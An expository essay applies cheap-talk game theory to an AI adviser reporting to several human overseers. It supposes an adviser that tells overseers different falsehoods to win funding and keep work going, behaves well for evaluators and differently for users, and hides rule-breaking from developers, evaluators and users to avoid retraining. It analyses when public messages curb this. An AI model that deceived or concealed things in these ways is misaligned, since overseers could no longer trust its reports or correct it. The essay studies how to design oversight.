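# Tailored messages to several principals and how public disclosure constrains them

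## One adviser and several overseers

Most game theory about a party who knows something others need in order to act deals with a single listener. With two or more listeners, the informed party can also choose whether to speak to them all at once or separately in private, where it can tell them different things. A politician meeting conservative and liberal constituents faces this choice, as does a firm whose claims about its profits matter both to the agency that rates its bonds and to the union that negotiates its wages. Both examples come from *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), which introduced the model that much of the later theory builds on.

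AI systems can now be in the same position. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe assistants that hold a private session with each team member, take in what all of them submit, and send each a personalised update. Such an assistant may know more than any one of the people it reports to.

### A project, a budget officer and a safety officer

Suppose an organisation uses an AI system to monitor an engineering project. The system is the *adviser* (economists say "sender"). It reports to two *overseers* ("receivers" or "principals"), a budget officer and a safety officer. Only the adviser knows the *state*, which here is whether the project is safe or unsafe. Each officer then chooses an *action*. The budget officer decides whether to release a repair fund, and wants to release it only if the project is unsafe. The safety officer decides whether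 to stop work, and wants to stop it only if the project is unsafe.

Suppose also that the adviser leans towards keeping the project running and well funded. From its side the ideal outcome is then a contradictory pair of beliefs: the budget officer thinks the project unsafe and pays, while the safety officer thinks it safe and lets work go on. Private messages allow the adviser to aim for both. (A "preference" in these models is only a ranking of outcomes that predicts which message the adviser will send. In an AI system it could come from training or from instructions, and the theory takes no view on whether anything like desire lies behind it.)

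Before any message arrives, each officer holds a *prior belief*, say a 30% chance that the project is unsafe. The message turns this into a *posterior belief*. How far the belief should move depends on the adviser's habits. Say that the adviser always reports "safe" to the safety officer when the project is safe, and that when it is unsafe the adviser reports "unsafe" half the time and "safe" the other half. Out of 100 such projects, 70 are safe and all 70 get a "safe" report. Of the 30 unsafe ones, 15 get a "safe" report too. So 15 of the 85 "safe" reports are wrong, and Bayes' rule gives

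P(unsafe | "safe") = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18.

An "unsafe" report, by contrast, settles the matter, because the adviser never sends one about a safe project.

Whether 18% is low enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an unsafe project is three times as bad for the safety officer as stopping a safe one, the officer should stop work whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in four. The officer would therefore stop work based on the 30% prior alone, but let it continue after a "safe" report lowers the chance to 18%.

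The adviser would not keep to this half-honest habit, because it is not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Wolitzky (2024) lists three conditions in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for an MIT game theory course: the adviser sends the message that serves it best given how the listener will respond, the listener acts as well as possible given the posterior, and the posterior follows from the adviser's actual habits by Bayes' rule. The half-honest habit fails the first condition, because the adviser does better by reporting every unsafe project as "safe". But then all 100 projects get the same report, which carries no information, so the safety officer's belief returns to 30% and the officer stops work.

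Economists call that outcome a *pooling* or *babbling* equilibrium. In a *separating* equilibrium, the message reveals the state and the listener believes it. Babbling is always an equilibrium when messages don't themselves affect anyone's payoff, since an adviser whom nobody heeds has no reason to be truthful, and nobody has reason to heed an adviser whose messages don't track the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find babbling an absurd prediction where both sides would gain from honesty, because people who share a language start from the usual meanings of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. Still, because babbling is always an equilibrium, a theorem showing honesty to be "possible" shows only that a separating equilibrium exists, not that the parties will end up in it.

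### What stands behind a message

The adviser's words in the example were *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Gibbons define as claims that nobody can verify, that bind nobody and that have no direct cost. A chat message stating that the project is safe fits this definition well. Cheap talk can still matter a great deal, but only through how listeners respond to it.

A second body of theory assumes *provable statements*. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, and describes its adviser as able to withhold information but not to lie. In the example, the adviser might attach a signed inspection certificate or leave it out, but could not forge one.

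The third assumption is *commitment*, which means that the adviser must follow a known rule for turning states into messages, fixed before it learns the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate it with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must by law report the full result. The rule need not be honest. If the half-honest habit above were binding, the safety officer would let 85 of the 100 projects continue even while knowing exactly how the adviser chooses its messages.

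*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) fits all three assumptions into one model with two settings. The first determines whether the adviser can misreport the state or only conceal it. The second is the probability, ρ, that the message comes from a rule the adviser announced before learning the state, rather than one the adviser chose privately afterwards. With ρ = 0, the model gives cheap talk if misreporting is possible and provable disclosure if it is not. With ρ = 1 and misreporting possible, it gives Bayesian persuasion. Many real advisers probably have a ρ between 0 and 1. For example, a company that publishes rules for its AI model's behaviour, and whose AI model follows them most of the time, has made a partial commitment to its listeners.

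### Why one listener believes a biased adviser only in part

In the two-state example, the adviser's temptation to lie was so strong that honest communication broke down. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed, for one adviser and one listener, that milder conflicts can allow communication that falls between full honesty and babbling.

Suppose the adviser reports only to the budget officer. The state is a number θ between 0 and 1, the share of the repair fund that the project needs, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The officer wants to grant exactly θ, while the adviser wants a grant of θ + b, where b is the adviser's *bias*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the grant and its own ideal. Both sides know that b is 0.1.

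Precise reports cannot work here. If the officer believed the adviser's numbers, an adviser with a project needing 0.3 would report 0.4. If the officer learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would report 0.5, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can still be useful, because it does not have to be precise to be meaningful. If the officer only ever believes one of a few things, the available exaggerations may all be too large to tempt the adviser.

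Suppose, then, that the adviser says "low" when the need is below some cutoff *t* and "high" when it is above. The officer responds to each word with the average need it implies, *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". For the scheme to hold, an adviser whose project sits exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so its ideal grant, *t* + b, must lie midway between the two grants:

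*t* + b = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser whose project needs 0.2 wants 0.3. "Low" would leave it 0.15 short and "high" would overshoot by 0.35, so it truthfully says "low". The officer learns something, though much less than the adviser knows. The average squared error of the grant falls from about 0.083 with no information to about 0.031.

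A larger bias lowers the cutoff, and at b = 0.25 it reaches zero and only babbling remains. A small enough bias supports three or more words. Crawford and Sobel proved that under fairly general conditions every equilibrium divides the states into intervals in this way. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences get closer. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixed errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.) With squared losses, as Wolitzky points out, both sides prefer more informative equilibria, so an adviser that cannot be fully believed is also worse off.

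### Private, public, compared and checked

A second overseer changes the adviser's calculation, because a message that both overseers read has to serve two purposes. Farrell and Gibbons compare private messages with a public one. They call the effect *discipline* when the public message makes honesty possible, and *subversion* when it prevents honesty that one overseer could have had in private. Two other arrangements look similar but work differently.

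With *private messages*, each officer sees only the message addressed to that officer. With a *public message*, both officers read the same text, and all three people know that they do. That knowledge matters because the adviser would still write as if in private if the safety officer secretly read the budget officer's mail. With *cross-checking*, the adviser can still write two messages, but the officers later compare all or part of them. This affects what the adviser writes only if the adviser expects it, and it helps the officers only if they do it before they act. *Fact-checking* compares a message with the project itself, for instance by sending an inspector to the site, and doesn't require a second officer.

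Suppose the project is unsafe. The table shows what the officers could detect under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | "Unsafe" to the budget officer, "safe" to the safety officer | "Safe" to both officers |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Neither officer notices | Neither officer notices |
| One public message | Impossible | Neither officer notices |
| Private messages, later compared | Both see a contradiction, but not which report is false | Neither officer notices |
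| Message checked against the facts | The check shows which report is false | The check shows that both are false |

If the adviser tells every overseer the same falsehood, only the fact check catches it. Public messages and comparisons can help only by changing what the adviser chooses to send.

### When tailoring deceives

Tailoring a message to its reader is often useful. The safety officer needs pressure readings and the budget officer needs invoices. Confidentiality can also require different answers to related questions. In one test by Yang and colleagues, an assistant controls access to a salary database that a human resources director may query and an engineer may not, so an assistant that gave both of them the same full answer would fail.

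Separating this from deceptive tailoring requires a definition of deception, preferably one that does not depend on knowing what a machine intends. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Park and colleagues' earlier definition of deception as the production of outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. This covers outright fabrication, omission, and what Shi and colleagues call pragmatic distortion, in which every statement is true but the framing misleads. For example, an adviser would be distorting if it reported that "the last inspection found no leaks" when that inspection took place before anyone turned on the pumps.

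*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. A message deceives if some other available message would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. With two states, "closer" means a higher probability on the true one. Under the half-honest habit, a "safe" report about an unsafe project leaves the safety officer with an 18% belief that the project is unsafe, when an "unsafe" report would have raised it to 100%. The "safe" report therefore deceives the officer, even though the officer understands the habit and reasons perfectly. Under babbling, the same false report is a lie but deceives nobody, because no other report would have changed the officer's beliefs either.

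But Sobel's test, applied literally, also rules out confidentiality, because a fuller answer would nearly always have left the engineer better informed. A reasonable fix is to compare the message only with others the adviser was allowed to send. Tailoring is then harmless if no permitted message would have given that overseer a more accurate belief about the facts relevant to the decision. Refusals need care under this rule because they can also inform or mislead. An adviser that always declines to discuss salaries reveals nothing by refusing. But if it declines to discuss safety only when there is a problem, its refusal reveals the problem to an alert listener and may mislead an inattentive one.

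Leaving intent out obscures the distinction Shi and colleagues draw between *behavioural* deception, a side effect of training such as an invented citation, and *strategic* deception, in which the system selects a misleading output because it serves some objective. The two can produce identical text, but the theory of public messages is about incentives, which can only change outputs that respond to them. If an assistant gives two officers conflicting figures because it made up both, there is no particular reason to expect a shared mailing list to prevent this, though comparing the figures would still reveal the conflict.

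### Developers, evaluators and users

The two officers in the example are both users of the AI system. A language model also has other audiences, which Shi and colleagues group by stage of the model's life. *Developers* train the model, and this category includes the training process itself. *Evaluators* assess its behaviour, capabilities or alignment with human aims. *Users* interact with it once it is in service. Each can act as an overseer. Developers can retrain the model, evaluators can advise against its release, and users can follow its advice or ignore it. A model could tailor its behaviour to these audiences, which may never meet, by behaving well for evaluators and differently for users.

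Sources use the word "developers" differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, which can conflict. Developers there are evidently separate from the company that trains the model, whereas Shi and colleagues use the word to include those who train it.

Suppose an AI adviser would mislead at least one of its overseers in private. For any of these audiences, the question is whether the overseers' beliefs about the state would be more accurate if they all received one public message or could compare their private ones. Fewer contradictions would not be enough to show that their beliefs had improved, since the adviser can remove a contradiction by telling everyone the same falsehood or by telling everyone nothing.

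## When a public message is more credible than a private one

In the engineering example, whether a public message would make the adviser honest depends on how much the adviser wants work to continue, how much it wants the repair fund, and whether either of these changes with the state. Farrell and Gibbons show this in the smallest model where the question arises, with two states, two overseers and two actions for each overseer.

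### Four payoffs

As with the two officers, each overseer has one action that suits each state. Farrell and Gibbons assume that each overseer always gains by matching the state and doesn't care what the other one does. (An overseer with a single action that is best in both states would have no use for the message.)

The adviser's payoff is the sum of two parts, one from each overseer's action. Let v₁ be the adviser's gain when the project is safe and the safety officer takes the matching action rather than the mismatched one. Let v₂ be the same gain when the project is unsafe, and let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains for the budget officer's action. The payoff from a mismatched action can be set to zero because the adviser only compares outcomes within the same state. A negative value means that the adviser would prefer the overseer to take the mismatched action in that state.

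Suppose the safety officer believes whatever the adviser says in private. If the project is safe, the truth earns the adviser v₁ and a lie earns 0. If it is unsafe, the truth earns v₂ and a lie earns 0. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if v₁ and v₂ are both positive. (At exactly zero it is still an equilibrium, but only because the adviser is indifferent.) The same goes for w₁ and w₂ with the budget officer. In public, a lie misleads both officers at once and earns nothing from either, so the adviser is honest if

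v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

The public game is thus the sum of two private ones, as Battaglini and Makarov (2010) point out in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, which tests the model in the laboratory. If both officers believe the adviser, it can bring about any of four combinations of actions in private, but only two in public, continue-and-withhold or stop-and-release. It cannot publicly bring about continue-and-release, the combination it wants most. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, describe the public message as a commitment not to tell each listener a different lie. The adviser gives up flexibility and may gain credibility, a trade-off that Du, Li and Xu (2026) trace to this model in *Going Public*, their study of committees.

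Five cases are possible. The numbers below illustrate each of them.

| Case | First overseer (v₁, v₂) | Second overseer (w₁, w₂) | Sum | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | First only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) | Neither | Yes |
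| Subversion | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | First only | No |
| No communication | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (6, −2) | Neither | No |

### Temptations that cancel, and temptations that don't

The engineering example fits the mutual discipline row. Keeping work going is worth 3 to the adviser if the project is safe but only 1 if it is unsafe, while the repair fund is worth 1 if the project is safe and 3 if it is unsafe. In private, the adviser would tell the safety officer "safe" and the budget officer "unsafe" whatever the facts, so neither officer believes the adviser. In public, both officers hear the same message, so the adviser can get only one of the two benefits. Telling the truth secures the fund if the project is unsafe and keeps work going if it is safe. Either way the adviser gets 3, compared with 1 from lying. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a firm may be in this position when it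 wants bond raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor.

Opposite temptations make the adviser honest in public only if it also cares more about the fund than about continuing when the project is unsafe, and the reverse when it is safe. Suppose instead that continuing is worth 2 and the fund is worth 1 in both states. Then v = (2, −2) and w = (−1, 1), the sums are 1 and −1, and the adviser announces "safe" every time. In general, if the adviser's stakes do not depend on the state, one sum is the negative of the other. Both can then be non-negative only if both are zero, which requires the two stakes to be equal. So an adviser that wants its project running and funded, whatever the facts, will almost never be fully honest in public.

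The adviser might still be honest some of the time. Goltsman and Pavlov note that Farrell and Gibbons considered only *pure* strategies, in which nobody randomises, and that some cases without full honesty have partly informative equilibria in *mixed* strategies, in which somebody does. The adviser with fixed stakes of 2 and 1 is an example. As before, 30 projects in 100 are unsafe and the safety officer stops work if the chance of danger exceeds 25%. Suppose the budget officer releases the fund only if that chance exceeds 50%, and the adviser reports every safe project and about 23 of the 30 unsafe ones as "safe", but admits the danger in the other 7. A "safe" report then implies a 25% chance of danger, which leaves the safety officer indifferent and willing to let work continue half the time. That gives the adviser 1 on average (half of 2), the same as it gets from the fund if it admits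 the danger, so it has no reason to change how it reports. The officers learn of about 7 unsafe projects that they would not have heard about in private.

One-sided discipline requires only one overseer to whom the adviser would report honestly in private. In the table, the adviser's interests agree with the first overseer's, and the adviser mildly prefers that the second be wrong. A public lie would leave the adviser 1 better off with the second overseer but 3 worse off with the first. If the sizes are reversed, as in the subversion row, making the message public deprives the first overseer of the honest report it would get in private, and the second gains nothing.

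Farrell and Gibbons use one firm to illustrate both discipline and subversion. In private, the firm can speak credibly to the capital market but not to a rival that is thinking of entering its industry, because it would always try to scare the rival off. If the capital market matters more to the firm, the rival can learn from its public statements. If keeping the rival out matters more, neither audience can learn from them. Farrell and Gibbons also give letters of recommendation as a possible example of subversion, because a referee may be less candid if the candidate will read the letter. The line between discipline and subversion is sharp only because the model has two states. With three, public messages might reveal one state without distinguishing the other two, so that one audience learns more than in private and the other learns less.

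### One falsehood for everyone

Publicity does not make the adviser more credible in the last row of the table, although that row looks like mutual discipline with one pair of numbers swapped. Here a site director replaces the budget officer and will build a second plant to the same design only if the first is safe. The adviser wants work to continue and also wants the second plant, so its payoffs with each overseer are (3, −1). If the project is safe, telling the truth in public gains the adviser 6. If the project is unsafe, admitting the danger loses the adviser 1 in private with either overseer and 2 in public. The incentives to lie add up instead of cancelling, and a third overseer of the same kind would raise the public loss to 3.

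Randomising does not help here either. The adviser wants the same two decisions in both states, and both overseers become more willing to take them as they grow more confident that the project is safe. The adviser will therefore always send whichever message makes the project sound safest, so no message can change what either overseer does. A longer conversation may not help. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a model of mistrust between two parties, the only stationary equilibria are babbling ones for any finite number of rounds of free private messages. In a model with graded bias, Goltsman and Pavlov find that public and private communication are equivalent if the two overseers have the same preferences.

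The outcome depends on how well the overseers understand the adviser. A safety officer who knows the adviser's payoffs ignores the report and stops all 100 projects, including the 70 safe ones. A safety officer who believes the adviser when it says "safe" lets all 30 unsafe projects continue, and an equally trusting site director builds 30 unsafe plants. Replacing the private reports with one public message would change neither outcome. If the two overseers compared their private reports, they might even treat the agreement as confirmation, though it adds no evidence because both reports come from the same adviser.

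This is probably the most important case for deceptive advice. The adviser in the original example wants its overseers to hold contradictory beliefs only because one of them responds to danger by handing over money. Many things an adviser might want to hide would bring it no such benefit if revealed. If an AI system has broken a rule or done its work badly, its developers may retrain it, evaluators may advise against releasing it, and users may stop relying on it. If it wants to avoid all of these responses, the same false account will suit every audience. The model therefore predicts that publicity won't help with the kind of concealment overseers would most want to prevent.

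Widening the audience might help if the new member gives the adviser a reason to admit the problem. Suppose the budget officer, with payoffs (−1, 3), joins the safety officer and the site director as a reader of the public message. The sums become 5 and 1, and honesty is an equilibrium again. McLean's (2008) master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extends the Farrell and Gibbons model and works through a similar case with a politician and three audiences. The politician's payoffs are (10, −10) with voters, who like high spending, and (1, 6) with each of the other two audiences, foreign investors and the European Union. Speaking to the voters and one other audience gives sums of 11 and −4, so the voters learn nothing. With all three audiences present, the sums are 12 and 2, and the politician can be believed. The effect of adding readers depends on who they are and how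 strongly the adviser cares about their responses. Adding readers who would all punish the same admission makes honesty harder.

### Does honesty in private carry over to public?

Farrell and Gibbons prove (Proposition 1) that if the adviser has incentives to be honest with each overseer in private, it also has incentives to be honest with both in public. This follows because if v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂ are all non-negative, so are their sums. The converse fails, as the discipline cases show. One overseer's presence can spoil communication with the other, but in this model that can't happen when the adviser would be honest with each of them in private.

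The result covers only full honesty. McLean shows that with three states, the adviser can sometimes tell each overseer something useful in private but nothing useful in public. She calls this *mutual subversion*. In her example, an organiser plans one of three projects and approaches two sponsors. The first sponsor favours Project One, accepts Project Two and would work against Project Three. The second favours Three, accepts Two and would work against One. Each sponsor has three possible responses, one suited to each project.

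The following numbers satisfy McLean's conditions. All three projects are equally likely beforehand. The organiser gets 1, 1 and −2 if the first sponsor responds correctly to Projects One, Two and Three respectively, and −2, 1 and 1 if the second sponsor does. For a correct response to each project, in the same order, the first sponsor gets 1, 3 and 2, and the second gets 2, 3 and 1. A wrong response gives everyone zero.

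In private, the organiser can credibly tell the first sponsor either "it is One" or "it is not One". The sponsor prepares for Two if it hears "not One", because being right about Two is worth more than being right about Three. An organiser who is planning Three therefore avoids opposition, and would gain nothing by claiming One instead. In the same way, the organiser can tell the second sponsor "Three" or "not Three".

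In public, the organiser's total payoff from announcing its project is −1 for Project One, 2 for Project Two and −1 for Project Three. Announcing Project One earns 1 from the first sponsor but loses 2 from the second, so the organiser conceals it. The same is true of Project Three with the sponsors reversed. The organiser could still announce only whether the project is Two. But on hearing "not Two", the first sponsor would prepare for Project Three and the second for Project One, which are the hostile responses, so an organiser with either project would claim Two as well. Randomised messages don't help, because any belief that leads the first sponsor to support Project One also leads the second to oppose it. Both sponsors therefore prepare for Project Two whatever they hear, and both know less than they would have in private.

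Goltsman and Pavlov write that mutual subversion cannot happen in either their model or Farrell and Gibbons's, but becomes possible once the adviser can make provable claims. McLean's example shows that it can also happen without them. The difference seems to be that Goltsman and Pavlov's states and actions lie along a line, whereas the three projects have no order that affects anyone's payoff. McLean also proves that if both private conversations single out the same state, a public one can too, which limits the problem. The problem arises when the adviser is candid with different overseers about different things, as an assistant that serves several departments might well be.

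### When the adviser would rather say nothing

Babbling is also an equilibrium whenever public honesty is, so we need a reason to expect one rather than the other. The overseers always do at least as well under honesty as under babbling, since better information can't hurt them here. (It could if one overseer's payoff depended on how the other reacted to learning that the first was informed.) An adviser facing one overseer with two actions also does at least as well under honesty, because an adviser who is believed can bring about either action, including the one the overseer would have chosen with no information.

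This argument can fail with two overseers, as Farrell and Gibbons show with a boss and two candidates for one promotion. The boss knows who will get it. Each candidate can stay or take an outside job, and wants to stay only if the promotion is coming. If both think their chances are about even and consider that worth staying for, they stay as long as the boss reveals nothing. An honest public announcement would drive one of them away, so a boss who wants to keep both does better by staying silent.

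The mutual discipline numbers, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), fit this story. The boss gains 3 from keeping the candidate who wins the promotion and loses 1 if the other leaves. The boss earns 2 by being honest and 3 by staying silent.

The same thing can happen with the two officers, depending on their prior beliefs. Suppose the budget officer now releases the fund if the chance of danger exceeds 10%, while the safety officer's threshold for stopping work stays at 25%. With a 30% prior and no information, the safety officer stops work and the budget officer releases the fund. The adviser then gets 0 if the project is safe and 2 if it is unsafe, compared with 2 in both states from honesty. With a 20% prior, work continues and the budget officer still releases the fund. The adviser then gets 3 in both states by saying nothing, because the officers, being uncertain, choose the combination of actions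 that it could otherwise get only by telling them different things.

Farrell and Gibbons call the second situation *incoherent*: without information, one overseer acts as if the project were safe and the other as if it were unsafe. There is nothing irrational about this, since the two officers care differently about the two kinds of mistake. It occurs here whenever the prior chance of danger lies between 10% and 25%. If the situation is coherent, the adviser always does at least as well with honesty. If it is incoherent, the answer depends on the case:

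- Under full communication, the adviser still prefers honesty.
- Under one-sided discipline, it may prefer silence on average but not in both states. With payoffs of (3, 3) from the safety officer and (−1, −1) from the budget officer, and a 20% chance of danger, honesty always earns 2. Silence earns 3 if the project is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, or 2.2 on average.
- Under mutual discipline, it may prefer silence whatever the state, as the boss does.

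Mutual discipline is therefore less dependable than the table suggests. Publicity helps most in this case, because it allows an honest public message where private messages to either principal would be useless, but the adviser may also have the most reason here to stay vague.

Farrell and Gibbons support these predictions with Farrell's test of *neologism-proofness*. Babbling fails this test if the adviser could abandon it by making an unexpected but believable speech. At the 30% prior, an adviser with a safe project could say, "You weren't expecting information from me, but the project is safe, and I would gain by convincing you of this only if it were true." The claim about its incentives is correct, because convincing the officers would raise its payoff from 0 to 2 if the project were safe and lower it from 2 to 0 if it were not. Babbling therefore fails the test. At the 20% prior, the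 adviser would not want to make such a speech, so babbling passes.

The test has weaknesses. It assumes that the adviser can say something unexpected, which a report form with fixed fields might not allow. With three states, it also sometimes rules out every equilibrium. McLean gives an example with two equilibria, one partly informative and one babbling, in which the adviser could upset either with a credible speech. Farrell tentatively suggests that behaviour may never settle down in such cases.

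### Who chooses the forum

So far, someone else has decided whether the adviser speaks in public or in private. If the situation is coherent, it matters little who decides, because everyone prefers a forum in which the adviser can be honest. Farrell and Gibbons expect the adviser to speak publicly under mutual discipline and, under subversion, to inform one overseer privately and leave the other uninformed.

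In incoherent situations the parties disagree. An adviser that profits from the officers' uncertainty can preserve it by choosing private meetings, where everyone knows to ignore what it says. Farrell and Gibbons predict that such an adviser might refuse to speak in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private. Overseers who hope to benefit from mutual discipline would then have to insist on a public report that answers the question, since the adviser can babble in public too.

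An adviser that picks the forum after learning the state may reveal information through its choice. McLean shows that, with two states, the adviser never does better this way than with a forum fixed in advance. If it chose "public" in one state and "private" in the other, both overseers could infer the state from the choice. The adviser would then do no better than with an honest public message, and if it lacked the incentive to send one, it would also lack the incentive to choose the forum honestly.

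With three states, the adviser can gain from choosing when to speak in public, and the overseers need not lose. McLean returns to the firm with a rival and a credit market, and lets the firm be very strong, middling or weak. Suppose the firm's payoffs in these states are (2, −1, −3) with the rival and (1, 2, 2) with lenders, and that both audiences treat it as middling unless they learn otherwise. In private, the firm can be honest with lenders but not with the rival, which gives it 1, 1 and 2 in the three states. In public, it can credibly reveal only whether it is very strong, which gives it 3, 1 and 0. If it speaks in public when it is very strong and in private otherwise, it gets 3, 1 and 2. The rival then learns as much as it would if every statement had to be public, and the lenders learn more, because they can also tell a middling firm from a weak one.

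## Partial honesty, mixed channels and committee votes

If there are only two states and nobody randomises, a public message reveals either everything or nothing. But many reports are about quantities, such as how worn a machine is, and an adviser can be vague about a quantity without hiding it completely. Goltsman and Pavlov allow for this by adding a second overseer to Crawford and Sobel's model.

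### Two overseers who act like one

Suppose the state θ is the wear on a plant's machinery, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The budget officer sets maintenance spending and the safety officer sets the number of inspections. Both settings use the same scale as θ and measure changes from last year, so they can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The adviser wants both settings to equal θ. The budget officer wants θ + b₁ and the safety officer wants θ + b₂, so a positive bias means the officer wants a higher setting than the adviser does. Losses are squared distances, as before, and the adviser's loss is the sum of its losses from the two settings.

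In private, each conversation goes as it would if the other officer did not exist, so advice can still be useful only if the officer's bias is within the limit of 1/4 in either direction. The adviser can tell an officer everything only if that officer's bias is zero.

In public, both officers form the same estimate of the wear, *m*, and choose *m* + b₁ and *m* + b₂. If b̄ is the average of the two biases, the adviser's loss is

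(*m* + b₁ − θ)² + (*m* + b₂ − θ)² = 2(*m* + b̄ − θ)² + (b₁ − b₂)²/2.

The adviser's message affects only *m*, and the last term does not contain *m*. The adviser therefore chooses its public message as if it were writing to a single officer whose bias is b̄.

Averaging also works for other loss functions, provided that the adviser's losses from the two settings take the same form. If the adviser cares more about one setting than the other, squared losses give a weighted average. Goltsman and Pavlov note in a 2008 working paper that this extends to more than two overseers. The same mathematics applies to an adviser who writes to one officer without knowing which of the two will read the message.

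### Three pairs of biases

When the adviser has only two public messages, "low" and "high", the cutoff between them is at 1/2 + 2b̄. The calculation is the same as for a single listener, except that the sign is reversed because the bias now belongs to the officers. The table shows the most the adviser can credibly reveal for three pairs of biases.

| Budget officer's bias | Safety officer's bias | Average | In private | In public |
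|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Nothing to either | Everything to both |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Everything to the budget officer, nothing to the safety officer | Nothing to either |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Everything to the budget officer, nothing to the safety officer | Whether the wear exceeds 0.9 |

In the first row, the adviser would privately exaggerate the wear to the budget officer, who underspends, and play it down to the safety officer, who inspects too much. Suppose the adviser instead overstates the wear by Δ in a public report that both officers believe. The adviser's loss is then (Δ − 1/2)² + (Δ + 1/2)² = 2Δ² + 1/2, which is smallest when Δ = 0. Exaggerating would bring one setting closer to the adviser's ideal but push the other further away, and the second effect is larger.

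Full honesty requires the biases to cancel exactly, but the officers do not lose much information when the biases nearly cancel. With biases of −0.5 and 0.4, for example, the adviser can send one of three public messages, which together reduce the officers' average squared error by about four-fifths.

The only change from the first row to the second is that the budget officer now agrees with the adviser. This makes the public message worthless, because nothing offsets the adviser's temptation to understate the wear to the safety officer. An overseer whose bias is opposite to the safety officer's is therefore more useful here for keeping the public message honest than an impartial one.

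In the third row, the adviser says "low" nine times out of ten. The officers estimate the wear at 0.45 after "low" and 0.95 after "high". If the wear is exactly 0.9, "low" leads to settings of 0.45 and 0.85, while "high" leads to 0.95 and 1.35. Each pair contains one setting 0.05 from the adviser's ideal and one 0.45 away, so the adviser is indifferent between the messages, as it must be at the cutoff.

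### Which channel the adviser prefers

The public message in the third row gives the safety officer some information but gives the budget officer much less than private messages do. In private, the budget officer's average squared error in estimating the wear is 0 and the safety officer's is 0.083. In public, each has an error of 0.061, so the total is lower in private.

With squared losses, the adviser's expected loss is the sum of the two officers' errors plus b₁² + b₂², which no message can change. The adviser therefore also prefers the channel with the lower total error. If the budget officer's bias is zero, the adviser prefers to speak publicly when the safety officer's bias is between 1/4 and about 0.29, and privately when it is higher.

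More generally, Goltsman and Pavlov find that private messages are at least as good for the adviser when the average bias is large. Public messages are better when the average bias is small and the overseers differ widely. When the average bias is small and the overseers are fairly similar, either channel can be better, and the ranking can reverse repeatedly as a bias changes, because each channel improves in steps, each time it can support another distinct message.

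Public messages can help even when both overseers are biased in the same direction. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser can credibly send each officer one of two messages in private, and the officers' errors are 0.031 and 0.061. With a public message that takes one of two values, each officer's error is 0.043. The total error is about 5% lower, although the budget officer does better with private messages. So the earlier warning about overseers who share a bias applies in full only when their preferences are identical or when the average bias is too large for any public message to be credible.

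The adviser's preference is a poor guide for an organisation that cares more about some decisions than others. If inspections prevent fatal accidents and maintenance spending only affects costs, the organisation might want a public report when the biases are 0 and 0.4, even though the adviser would prefer to speak privately and private reports would reduce the officers' total error.

### A public statement followed by private detail

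An adviser can also combine private and public messages. Suppose the biases are 0 and 1/4. In private, the adviser can tell the budget officer everything and the safety officer nothing. In public, it can reveal whether the wear exceeds 0.75. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a scheme that the adviser prefers to either of these. The adviser first announces publicly whether the wear is "low" or "high", with a cutoff at √3 − 1, or about 0.73. It then privately tells the budget officer the exact wear if the announcement was "high", but gives neither officer more detail if it was "low".

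| Channel | Budget officer's error | Safety officer's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Public only | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.073 |
| Public, then private | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.067 |

The scheme works because it gives the adviser a reason not to understate the wear. Saying "low" would restrain the safety officer, but the adviser could then no longer give the budget officer an exact figure. If the wear is exactly at the cutoff, "low" leads to settings of 0.37 for spending and 0.62 for inspections, while "high" leads to 0.73 and 1.12, and the adviser loses the same amount either way. With private messages alone, the adviser would tell the budget officer "0.73" and the safety officer "low" to get the better setting from each, but the public announcement prevents this.

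But the scheme requires the adviser to say nothing to the budget officer after announcing "low", even though the two then agree completely and would both gain from talking. If they did talk, the adviser would no longer lose anything by announcing "low", and the safety officer would have no reason to believe it. Goltsman and Pavlov concede that such an equilibrium may seem unnatural for this reason. To use the scheme, an organisation would have to block a private conversation that would, on its own, be entirely honest.

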